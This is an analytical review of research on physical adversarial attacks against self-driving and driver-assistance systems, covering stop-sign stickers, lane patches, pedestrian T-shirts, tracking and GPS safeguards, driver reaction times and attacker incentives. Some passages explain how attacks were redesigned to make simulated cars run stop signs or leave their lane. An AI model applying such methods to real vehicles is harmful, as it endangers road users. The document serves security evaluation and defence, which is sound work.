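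Wang, Xie and colleagues used a more general version, in which x can differ from one stretch of road to the next, to score the three attacks again on academic models. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, Eykholt's stickers succeeded in 56.8% of frames but 6.6% of approaches. Jia's attack succeeded in 47.5% of frames and 5.2% of approaches, and Zhao's in 87.1% and 45.1%. On six models the attacks were not designed for, they succeeded on average in 39.1% of frames and 12.6% of approaches.

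On the same measure, an appearing attack from Zhao's paper reached 87.6% when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and 64.2% otherwise. It had looked weaker than the paper's hiding attack on the usual per-frame measure, which therefore ranked the two in the wrong order for a car that remembers signs.

These scores are rough, partly because nobody outside the companies knows t. A look of one second was always enough, so t is at most one second, and the researchers averaged over values down to 0.05 seconds. For a sign detectable from 30 metres and a car at 25 mph (40 km/h), m could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 54. The segments are also unlikely to be independent, since a pattern that fools a model at 25 metres will probably fool it at 20 metres too. If so, hiding attacks succeed more often than x^m suggests, and appearing attacks succeed less often than their formula suggests.

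The measure also counts detections that come too late for the car to stop. Eykholt's stickers were weakest between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, where they worked in only 10% of frames. But a car travelling at 25 mph and braking at 6 m/s² needs more than 10 metres to stop, so it will overshoot if it first detects the sign at that range. At that speed, with t set to one second, the formula gives the stickers a success rate of about 10% over the full 30 metres, or about 44% if the last 10 metres are left out. The lower figure is right for a dashboard display, but it understates how easily the stickers can fool a car that has to brake for the sign.

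### What memory does not explain

The theory predicts that a car that remembers stop signs is harder to fool than one that doesn't. In the rooftop tests, C1 had no memory for stop signs but resisted all six versions of the attack. C2, which did remember them, was the only car fooled. Memorization may have protected C3 and C4, but it can't explain why C1 resisted the attacks.

The scoring may be part of the answer. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car could display the sign before passing it, so a car with no memory might also have defeated an attack through one well-timed detection. The cars' models could also differ. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that C2's manufacturer may have tuned its system to avoid false alarms, or may be slow to adopt newer models. Either could explain why a commercial product was easier to fool than the academic models in the original papers.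 They also suggest that manufacturers tune accuracy separately for each type of sign, since C2 missed no speed limit signs. Outsiders can't check any of these explanations.

Three runs per test are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. An attack that works half the time will fail all three runs in one test out of eight, and one that works 63% of the time will do so in 5% of tests, so three failures do not prove that a combination is safe. The two tests in which the attack succeeded all three times are just as uncertain, because an attack that works 37% of the time has a 5% chance of that result.

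The 84 failed runs are much stronger evidence when taken together. If all 28 attacks worked half the time, only three or four would have failed in every run. It is therefore safe to conclude that most of these attacks rarely work on these cars, but the runs are much weaker evidence that any particular attack never works.

Wang, Xie and colleagues say they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because the results did not vary. That is true of the tests they had in mind, but an exact binomial interval does not require variation, and it gives the 63% and 37% above. They argue more convincingly that each approach gave the car several chances to detect the sign, yet the outcome was the same in all three runs. They also had a practical reason to stop at three, since thirty runs per test would have taken at least ten hours for each car, and the light would have changed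 completely in that time.

The slow speed may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a street. According to the team's formula, a slower car has more chances to recognise the sign. With d at 30 metres and t at one second, m is about 2.7 at 25 mph but 13.4 at the 5 mph of the rooftop test. An attack with x = 0.8 would then succeed in 55% of approaches at 25 mph but only 5% at 5 mph. The formula is too crude to use for correcting the results, and the effect of speed would not apply to C1. But the test was harder for the attacker than a drive along a residential street would be, so the 6.67% could be too low.

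The test didn't measure braking either. It recorded what the display showed while a person drove. When the driver does the stopping, a missing stop-sign symbol has no direct effect on anyone. It matters more in a car that brakes for signs by itself, although such a car might also have a map that contains the sign. The temporary signs on the roof were not on any map.

The most important omission is appearing attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, and then concluded that memorization makes appearing attacks much easier. If they are right, the failure of 28 hiding attacks is very weak evidence about whether the same cars would accept a false stop sign. McAfee's tape was a third type of attack, which changed one sign into another. Whether this would work on a car with a memory depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which they leave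 for future work.

### From the detector to the brakes

In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how the same three attacks affect a car that has to stop. They printed the altered stop signs, filmed them beside a road from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of a few metres. They then simulated a car driving with those detection rates.

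The simulated car included tracking, planning and speed control, which tests of a single model leave out. Its tracker accepted an object only after the detector had found it in several consecutive frames, and dropped it only after several consecutive misses. The planner came from Baidu's Apollo driving software and the speed controller from OpenPilot. The team tested five pairings of attack and detector, with ten runs at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

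The car did not run the stop sign once, although the best attack had hidden the sign in 71.2% of frames.

The attacks were strong in the wrong places. A car at 30 mph that brakes at 6 m/s² needs this much road:

13.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 15 m

Zhao's attack hid the sign well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The tracker was therefore tracking the sign before it was too late for the car to brake. According to an earlier calculation cited by Shen and colleagues, a tracker may not lose an object even when an attack hides it in as many as 98% of frames.

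Wang, Luo and colleagues then asked whether an attacker who understood this could do better. The older attacks used expectation over transformation, which trains a pattern on many simulated views, and drew the sign's size in those views evenly from a range. A camera approaching at constant speed records more frames in which the sign is small, with the number of frames at roughly width s proportional to 1/s². With the sign and camera from the earlier example, the sign grows from 15 to 30 pixels wide over 25 metres of road, then from 30 to 60 pixels over the next 12.5 metres, in half as many frames.

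The team made two changes. It sampled the sizes in the proportions a real approach would produce, and it trained only on distances from the point where the detector first finds the sign to the last point where the car can still stop.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs in which the car ran the sign, original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's stickers, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
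| Jia's attack, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| Jia's attack, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia's attack, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| Jia's attack, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| Jia's attack, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The redesign raised the share of violations by about 70 percentage points on average. Both changes were necessary, since the first alone added about 20 points and the second alone about 28. The attack was weakest at low speed, where the car can brake later and the detector gets a closer view. Reaching 10% for YOLO v5 at 25 mph also required a further adjustment to the pattern.

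This limits what we can conclude from the zeros. The published attacks failed partly because their inventors had never optimized them for a car that tracks and brakes, and doing so removed most of the protection. However, the redesigned attacks were white-box attacks on open detectors, and nobody tested them on the four commercial cars on the roof. An obvious next experiment is to test whether a redesigned pattern transfers to C1 or C3.

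Even the original attacks sometimes worked when the team changed the simulated car's settings. When the car braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², it needed 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and at that distance Jia's attack hid the sign almost perfectly. The car then ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving system. When it braked hard, it never ran the sign with either group of settings.

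The team also tried a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. The original shirt led to an average collision rate of about 47%, and a redesigned version led to 82%. The paper's claim that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system therefore holds for stop signs under its main settings, but not for pedestrians.

### Rules that overrule the model

In the stop-sign simulations, the tracker protected the car by retaining earlier detections. Other parts of a driving system can also protect it by rejecting a command that the model has already given. Wong, Li and colleagues studied this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), using three complete driving programs, or agents, from a public competition in the CARLA simulator. They did not change the agents' submitted code or settings. The attacker knew the target agent's camera model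 but nothing about its other parts, and could place one printed patch in the scene.

Some patches were meant to make the car stop and others to make it steer out of its lane. The stopping attack worked on all three agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails). To check that the pattern itself made TCP stop, the team also tested a patch of random noise and a pattern they had not adjusted to the simulator's lighting. The car drove on in both cases.

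The same method worked on all three agents, but the researchers made a separate patch for each one, with full access to its model. The result does not show that one patch could stop any car.

Steering was much harder to attack. In TCP and NEAT, the model predicts a series of points for the car to drive through, and a controller turns these into steering commands. If the points lie too far from the direction of the next GPS target on the route, a rule discards them and the car steers towards the target instead. The patches shifted the predicted path, for example to the left on a straight road, but the car kept to its lane.

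When the team switched off TCP's rules to find out which part was responsible, the same patch pushed the car out of its lane. The attack on NEAT failed even without the rules, probably because of how its controller worked. The researchers calculated that TCP's GPS rules alone make the steering attack impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

The rules compare the car's direction with its route, and a car that brakes for no reason is still facing the right direction. That may be why the rules did not prevent the stopping attacks. A sudden stop is usually less dangerous than a swerve into oncoming traffic, but it can cause a rear-end collision, and a stationary robotaxi can block a street.

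The protection also depends on the position data. Wong and colleagues did not allow the attacker to interfere with GPS, but someone who could fake the satellite signals might use the same rule against the car. The simulation also made the attack easier, because the team had to switch off lighting effects on the patch after daylight in CARLA bleached its colours. A printed patch on a real road would have to work in sunlight.

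None of the three agents used lidar, and all date from 2021 or 2022. The study does not prove that a commercial car's controller would reject a false steering command. A carmaker could run the same experiment on its own software by forcing a wrong prediction into it and checking whether the car leaves its lane.

### Attacks that last longer

A sign or a patch on the road is in view for only a few seconds, and trackers and controllers usually filter out short errors. Several attacks from 2026 are designed to overcome this by keeping the false input in front of the camera for longer.

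*Beyond Crash* (2026) puts the pattern on a car that drives ahead of the victim, to lead it to a destination the attacker has chosen. The attacker's car shows a sequence of patches, each chosen to make the victim steer in a certain way, and uses GPS and its own camera to adjust the attack as both cars move. It also obeys traffic lights so that the victim does too. In CARLA, the attack worked on 34 of 39 routes (87%).

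This result is striking after the failed steering attacks on TCP and NEAT, and it suggests that a sustained attack can work where a single patch fails. However, it comes from a simulator, and the physical tests used a DonkeyCar, a small model car. The attacker also has to keep a vehicle with a screen in front of the victim for the whole journey, which is a lot of effort for one target. A natural defence to test would be a rule that compares the car's direction with its planned route, because a hijacked car must eventually leave that route.

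In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on pedestrians' T-shirts in the CARLA driving simulator. One pedestrian wearing the whole picture never made the car stop. Two pedestrians each wearing half of it brought the car to a full stop in 5 of 10 runs when they walked at the car's speed, but never when they stood still. This supports the idea that an error has to last to affect the driving.

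The test is much weaker evidence that the hidden pattern mattered. The car stopped in 5 of 10 runs with the hidden pattern, compared with 3 of 10 when two moving pedestrians wore an ordinary picture of a camellia and once when they wore plain shirts. The difference between 5 and 3 could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers applied to the detections but not to the stops, gives a p-value of about 0.65. Red flowers that look a bit like stop signs may be nearly as effective as an optimized attack, which would be a safety problem in its own right because people wear flowers without meaning any harm.

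The choice of agent also limits what the experiment can show. Of the 27 agents that the team considered, only SimLingo stopped at stop signs as the law requires. The other 26 might well have ignored the T-shirts, but only because they were already bad at obeying real signs, so their resistance to the attack would not have been a strength.

End-to-end driving models could have fewer separate stages to catch an error, but the results so far are mixed. *Off the Rails* (2026) added patches to recorded driving scenes and had end-to-end models plan a path. On one recording, the collision rate of two models rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. These figures are one sixth and one third, so they may rest on very few scenes. On a broader measure, the share of cases in which the model DiffusionDrive came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patches never made a model leave the road or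 drive the wrong way.

The paper calls this a realistic threat, but a recording does not change in response to the car's movements. If the planned path is slightly wrong, a real car sees the road from a new position a moment later and may then correct itself or drift further. Finding out which happens requires a closed-loop test, in which the car's movements change what it sees next.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) ran its attacks in closed loop, against models that reason about the scene before they choose a path. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, depending on which part of the model they targeted, and Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 was relatively robust. In some runs the car was already heading for an accident, and the attack happened to steer it away. The paper rightly does not count this in the model's favour. It also found that the size of the error in a model's plan poorly predicted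 whether the car would crash, as the stop-sign simulations had shown for older systems.

### How rarely anyone tests a real vehicle

Most of the evidence on complete systems therefore comes from simulators, and the two literature reviews suggest that most studies don't include even a simulator test of a complete system. In their 2022 count, Shen and colleagues found that only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection, the most popular subject, had tested a complete driving system in any form, a lower share than in the field as a whole. They list only three works that used a real vehicle: the projected phantoms, Jing and colleagues' lane stickers, and an attack on radar.

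According to the same review, security researchers in neighbouring fields test complete systems much more often, doing so in all the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition. Researchers who study driving systems have good reasons to use simulators. Drones and smart speakers are cheap, but Shen and colleagues put the price of a research vehicle at about $250,000. A team also needs a test site and has to keep its own people safe from an attack that is meant to cause a crash.

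The 2026 review by Khan and colleagues does not report how many of its 48 studies used production cars. Readers cannot work out the number from its table because it lists Tesla's Autopilot among the simulation tools.

The calls for better testing come largely from one group. Shen's review and both papers by Wang share several authors, so the same people found the gap, measured it and proposed the remedy. Wong's team at Carnegie Mellon University and Jamshidiyan Tehrani's in Lugano support their argument, as both also found that a model's errors often do not affect how the car drives. But none of the work described here includes a repeat of the rooftop test by a separate team, and the anonymous results make an exact repeat difficult.

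The equipment for broader tests is becoming available. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that can run the same attack in a simulator, on laboratory robots and on five commercial vehicles from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed. With similar platforms, several laboratories could test one set of attacks on many cars at realistic speeds, including the appearing attacks that the rooftop study left out.

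Robotaxis would be harder to test because outsiders cannot buy or rent one to experiment on. Many also combine cameras with lidar and radar, which researchers often recommend as a defence. Khan and colleagues found such recommendations in 16 of the 48 studies they reviewed, but criticise the papers for giving no evidence that the combined system would withstand the attack in question. A company that says its other sensors would catch the error is making the same untested assumption, although it could test this on its own cars.

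## Whether the driver can be counted on to intervene

Tesla's main answer to the 2019 sticker attack was that a driver can easily override the car, a reply companies often give. In the chain of conditions, this is a claim about N, the chance that neither the driver nor the software recovers in time.

Drivers can be counted on to correct the effects of some attacks. If a false lane line makes a car drift slowly to one side on a straight, empty motorway in daylight, a driver who has both hands on the wheel and is watching the road will see the edge of the lane getting closer and steer back. People who use driver assistance correct small errors like this all the time, and it makes no difference whether the error came from an attacker or from worn paint.

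Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from assistance systems on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They estimate that about three quarters of these conflicts ended within five seconds, but in 78.5% of the cases the time to a possible collision first fell lower than it had been before the system switched off. The collection contains only moments when a driver did take over, so it cannot be used to measure how often drivers miss an error.

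A decision by the regulator also supports the companies. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low. No attacker was involved, but several attacks on cameras also make a car brake for no reason, and most such events are probably survivable.

### How many seconds the driver has

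With faster errors, the question is how soon the car leaves its lane. If a car of width c is in the middle of a lane of width w, the gap on each side is:

d = (w − c) / 2

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, calculated this gap for a Toyota RAV4, including its mirrors. It was 0.735 metres in a motorway lane and 0.285 metres on a narrow local road. A car that travels at speed v and points away from the lane's direction by a small angle θ touches the line after:

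t = d / (v × sin θ)

If the car is going straight and the system then steers it sideways with a constant acceleration a, the time is:

t = √(2d / a)

| What the car does | Motorway, 100 km/h | Local road, 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Points 0.25 degrees off course | 6.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Points 1 degree off course | 1.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Steers sideways at 0.5 m/s² | 1.7 s | 1.1 s |
| Steers sideways at 3 m/s² | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |

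Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) reviewed drivers' reaction times in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*. A driver who is steering by hand needs about 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to respond to something urgent and surprising. With assistance switched on, the driver's hands may be off the wheel, and putting them back takes around 0.3 seconds. In one simulator study they cite, a gust of wind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane. Drivers using assistance took 1.27 seconds on average to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for those already steering.

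An attentive driver has plenty of time to correct a quarter-degree drift and a fair chance of correcting a one-degree drift. But if the system steers with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², the most it is allowed to apply according to Paula and colleagues, the car leaves its lane before most drivers have moved the wheel.

Some published takeover times are much longer. Wang and Zhou cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers who were asked to take over when nothing was urgent. Using those times to estimate how quickly drivers would react to a sudden swerve would exaggerate the danger.

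Reaction time also depends on the error itself. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, put drivers in a simulator in which the automatic steering failed without any warning. They measured how much time was left when the driver took over:

time left = time available when the failure begins − reaction time

Drivers reacted more slowly to milder failures, so a slow drift helps them less than it appears from the table. The team's statistical model predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Drivers on real roads might do even worse, because the participants had been told to watch for the car leaving the road, and every trial included some degree of failure.

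Paula and colleagues also ran their own simulator experiment with 32 people. It reproduced a failure they had recorded while driving a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a winding country road, where the assistance systems let the cars cross the centre line in tight bends. None of the participants kept the car in its lane. The system's warning was little help, because in the real cars it had appeared only after the car crossed the line. On a country road, that may leave very little time to avoid a collision.

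The same 32 drivers then experienced sudden braking for no reason. To override it, a driver has to press the accelerator, which is unnatural when a car brakes hard. Twenty-five of them did not override the braking, although half of the group had received the kind of information in a car manual. This result is compatible with NHTSA's finding of a low hazard, because there is often nothing close behind a car that brakes unnecessarily. The low hazard is therefore not good evidence that drivers can override the braking.

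### The dirty-road patch

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, their figure for the driver's reaction time. Their white-box attack targeted OpenPilot's lane-centring function with a printed road patch whose markings looked like dirt.

One misread image has almost no effect on the car. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can change, so at 72 km/h it could move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. For the attack to work, the error has to continue over successive images, but each wrong steering movement changes what the camera sees next. The team therefore used a model of the car's motion to predict the later images while designing the patch.

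The main test used 40 short recordings of real driving, half on motorways and half on local roads. The researchers added the patch to the images digitally and calculated the path the car would take. They tried to push the car both left and right in each recording, which gave 80 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of them, depending on how conspicuous the pattern was, and took about 0.9 seconds on average.

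They also tried drawing extra white lines in the same area, a more powerful version of the 2019 stickers. This worked in 53.75% of scenarios when the area was 36 metres long, but in only 2.5% when it was 12 metres long. Tencent's much shorter stickers had worked where the road had no lines, so their success is little evidence of what would happen in ordinary marked lanes. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also describes drawn lines as less effective than the patch, but calls them the more severe weakness because they are easier to put on a road.

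The 2.5-second reaction time came from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. These figures are for braking, but Sato and colleagues argued that they also suit a driver who has let the car steer, and that 2.5 seconds is probably too short for people who rely on the system. It looks too long for drivers who are paying attention, since Paula and colleagues measured steering reactions of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds with assistance on. Using the shorter times would not change the result much, because 0.9 seconds is shorter than both those times and 2.5 seconds.

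By a rough calculation, a car needs a sideways acceleration of about 1.8 m/s² to leave a motorway lane in 0.9 seconds from a straight course. If the driver reacts a little late, starting to steer back after 1.27 seconds, and slows the sideways movement at 3 m/s², the car ends up about 1.6 metres inside the next lane. The driver would get a fright on an empty road, but would probably hit a truck if there were one in that lane.

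To find out whether drivers would notice the patch and take over in time, the team showed 100 people a series of images from the driver's seat and asked at each one whether they would take over. Even with the most conspicuous pattern, fewer than 25% said they would do so before the attack began to work. For the fainter patterns, the share at 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane was about the same as for a clean patch. But the survey excluded anyone who would have taken over on the same road with no patch, which removed the most cautious people, and answering questions about pictures is different from driving.

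The researchers then tested whether a car's other safety systems would help. They installed OpenPilot in a Toyota Camry and fed the steering errors directly into its software on a dead-end road. At 45 km/h, the car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs. Automatic emergency braking never activated. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted.

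No car drove over a full-size printed patch in these tests. The team checked the printed pattern only on a miniature road with the real camera device, and could not say whether Tesla or General Motors systems would react the same way. The main results are for OpenPilot software from 2019. The study is good evidence that a lane-centring error can develop faster than a driver can correct it, but much weaker evidence that this patch would cause such an error in a car sold today.

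### Tests on newer versions of OpenPilot

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, added a simulated driver to a closed-loop test of OpenPilot 0.9.7. They changed the software's perception results by amounts that earlier studies had reported for patches, rather than showing it any patches. With no driver and no other safety system, every run ended in an accident.

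When the attack affected steering, a driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5% of the accidents. The share fell to 48.3% with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and to 40% with 3.5 seconds. The simulated driver never looked away from the road, so these figures apply to the attentive driver that companies assume. The attack did not cause all of the accidents, however. In one of the six traffic situations, OpenPilot crashed in half of the runs without any attack.

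Safety systems can also work against each other. When Chen and colleagues attacked steering and distance measurement together, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents. Adding automatic braking and a check that blocks extreme commands lowered the share to about 50%. The check seems to account for more of this drop than automatic braking does, since the driver and the check without automatic braking prevented just 38.3%. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the drop to automatic braking overriding the driver, which does not fit these results well.

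The 2026 version of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a test with a real car. Sunlight passed through openings in a canopy and formed bright stripes on the ground, and a Honda Civic running OpenPilot followed the stripes out of its lane and into cardboard barriers. Unlike the dirty-road study, this test showed a physical pattern steering a full-size car. But the lane was only 1.6 metres wide, narrower than the car, so the test provides little evidence of how long a driver would have to react on a normal road. In a separate study with simulated driving videos, 83.6% of participants missed the pattern. People who miss it get no early warning, though they might still react once the car starts to drift.

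### Whether drivers keep watching

All these comparisons assume the driver is ready to react. Driver assistance makes this less likely, because it leaves people with little to do except watch for rare errors. Paula and colleagues cite a long-term study by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, which found that drivers took their hands off the wheel more often as they got used to the system. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working, a longer interval than any in the table above.

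NHTSA found a similar problem in real crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the agency concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten.

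An attentive driver can brake or steer in far less time than that. The agency was studying crashes, so its figures do not show what share of drivers are inattentive. They do show that some drivers miss even a slow, visible danger, the case where the override argument should be strongest.

NHTSA also opened a review of the recall in April 2024 because cars with the update had crashed and its own early tests had raised concerns. It noted that owners had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could easily turn it off.

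Tesla's cars now use a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road, but some owners have found ways to defeat it. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes videos of people sleeping, playing games or working on a laptop while the car drives. One boasted that he had beaten the eye-tracking camera. The videos show that the monitoring can fail, and for these drivers N is close to 1. People post such videos because they are outrageous, so they are no guide to how common the behaviour is.

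Crash reports often leave the driver's role unclear. In September 2026 Lambert's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* reported that a Model Y had left a motorway in Missouri, and that Tesla's partly redacted filing listed driver assistance as engaged. Nothing suggests an attack, but outsiders cannot tell just from the system being on whether the driver was watching or tried to steer. Tesla has cabin cameras and steering data from many cars, and could publish how quickly drivers correct sudden errors, which would support its argument better than any simulator.

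### When nobody in the car can take over

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) confirms the launch and opens an audit of how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards. According to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026), dozens of Cybercabs entered service that day, and passengers cannot take control in an emergency. The argument that a driver can override the system does not apply to these cars or to Waymo's, so the company has to show that its own systems can recover from an error.

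The car can compare readings from different sensors. ABC News notes that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox add radar and lidar. An extra sensor helps only if the same attack does not affect it. In simulations by Chen and colleagues in which the attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, automatic braking prevented every accident when it had independent data, but only 19.2% when it used the falsified data. Cameras that point in different directions are partly independent, but a printed pattern that fools one may well fool another that runs similar software. Nobody has published a test of this on a Cybercab.

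If the software detects a problem that it cannot resolve, it can bring the car to a safe stop, ideally at the side of the road. Engineers call this reaching a minimal risk condition. The car still needs to perceive the road correctly while it slows down, which takes 4.6 seconds and 32 metres from 50 km/h with gentle braking at 3 m/s². The software also has to recognise that something is wrong, so an attack that makes it confidently detect a false lane, as the stickers did in 2019, might never trigger the stop.

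Remote staff can help with problems that a car has already detected, but they are too slow to correct a swerve. If sending the video and the reply takes a quarter of a second in total and the operator reacts in 1.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels more than 21 metres before the correction arrives, even if the operator was watching that car when the error began. Waymo says that its remote staff give the software information and advice, and that the software stays in control of the driving.

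There are also far fewer staff than cars. When a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation. The company later said that the surge had created a backlog and that slow responses had added to congestion. An attacker who could confuse many cars at once might overload the staff in the same way.

A safe stop also gives an attacker an easier goal. An attacker who wants to push a car into oncoming traffic has to produce a particular error and sustain it, while making the software unsure may be enough to block the car. Wong and colleagues found simulated cars easier to stop than to steer off course, and people have already blocked real robotaxis by much simpler means. A company could require stronger evidence before a car stops, but the car would then react later to some real hazards. Most companies would rightly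 accept more blocked cars to have fewer collisions. They then need a quick way to get a stopped car moving again, particularly if it is blocking an ambulance or standing in a fast lane.

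## Attackers' motives and the record of real incidents

Anyone who wants to block a robotaxi can stand in front of it. Attackers usually choose the easiest method that works, which weakens the claim that printed patterns and lasers threaten real traffic. In the chain of conditions, this concerns T, the chance that somebody wants the result enough to try, and in particular whether they would try it with a printed pattern or a laser.

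### A bag over the stop sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the best-known version of this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They were mainly criticizing research on defences, where well over fifty papers had tried to protect models against tiny changes to an image. Some of those papers cited the danger of altered road signs as a reason for the work. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash at a junction has no reason to keep the change tiny. They could cover the stop sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against every model.

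In February 1996, three teenagers in Florida died when they drove through a junction where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter for pulling up signs, but an appeals court later overturned the convictions.

Gilmer and colleagues added that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows signs down. A car that can safely cross a junction with a missing sign is also protected against a hiding attack, whatever the pattern on the sign.

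Appearing attacks also have simpler alternatives. Someone who wants a car to detect a false sign can hold up a real one, or wear a shirt with a road sign on it, which Gilmer and colleagues found on sale. The T-shirt attack that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues simulated needed two pedestrians in careful formation and still failed in half the runs. The pedestrians would probably have succeeded more often by stepping into the road.

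### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, extended the argument to attacks on machine learning in general. Attackers can use the gradients in the title to work out which way to nudge each pixel. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

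They then looked at phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company's image-based detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple. Attackers had blurred the logo in 23 cases and cropped it in 20. Nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient, though Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain. In slides for a 2023 talk, they wrote that they could not yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

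The phishing sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. A good adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the sample would have excluded it. The study is therefore convincing evidence that crude tricks are common and often work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

An attacker who buys a car can watch how it reacts to a sign and try again, whereas the phisher could not see the detector's score. This makes an attack on a car easier to prepare than phishing, but a crash is still less profitable than a stolen password.

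Later work has added little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese for this and reports no new search. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" cases and points out that academics carried out some of them without malice and that others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

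*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that experiments often give the attacker direct access to the model and skip the steps needed to get it. An intruder with that access would be a bigger problem than the adversarial example. The objection is sound for attacks that use malware to alter camera images, but not for tape on a road sign, which anyone can reach.

### When a subtle attack is worth the trouble

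Gilmer and colleagues conceded that an attacker may find a subtle attack easier to deny and may be able to use it for longer before anyone detects it.

A sticker that people can read through is also more selective than a missing stop sign. It endangers only cars with a particular kind of software, whereas a missing sign endangers every driver, so residents notice it and call the city. This selectivity would matter to someone who wants one company's cars to look dangerous, but not to someone who wants any crash.

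These advantages can be put into a simple sum. Let n be the number of times the attacker uses a method, p the chance that it works each time, V what a success is worth to them, q the chance of getting caught each time, L what getting caught would cost them, and C the cost of developing the method:

expected gain = n × (p × V − q × L) − C

In this invented example, a successful attack is worth $10,000 to the attacker and getting caught costs $50,000. The crude method costs $20, works half the time and gets the attacker caught 30% of the time. The subtle method costs $5,000 to develop, works 30% of the time and gets the attacker caught 2% of the time. On average, the crude method loses about $10,000 per use, while the subtle one gains $2,000 per use before development costs and recovers those costs by the third attempt.

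If the attacker does not care about getting caught, L is zero. The crude method gains $5,000 per use and costs almost nothing to develop, so the subtle one never becomes as profitable. The cheaper-alternative argument therefore applies well to reckless attackers but only weakly to patient ones who have a lot to lose.

Researchers rarely publish numbers that would help estimate C. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Researchers usually count queries to the model instead, which can mislead. In a contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team of two needed 320 queries and finished after 42 days. The third-placed entrant needed 608 queries but worked alone and finished after 12 days.

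Attackers do not have to develop a method themselves. They can buy one or find it online, as car thieves already do, and then need only the nerve to use it.

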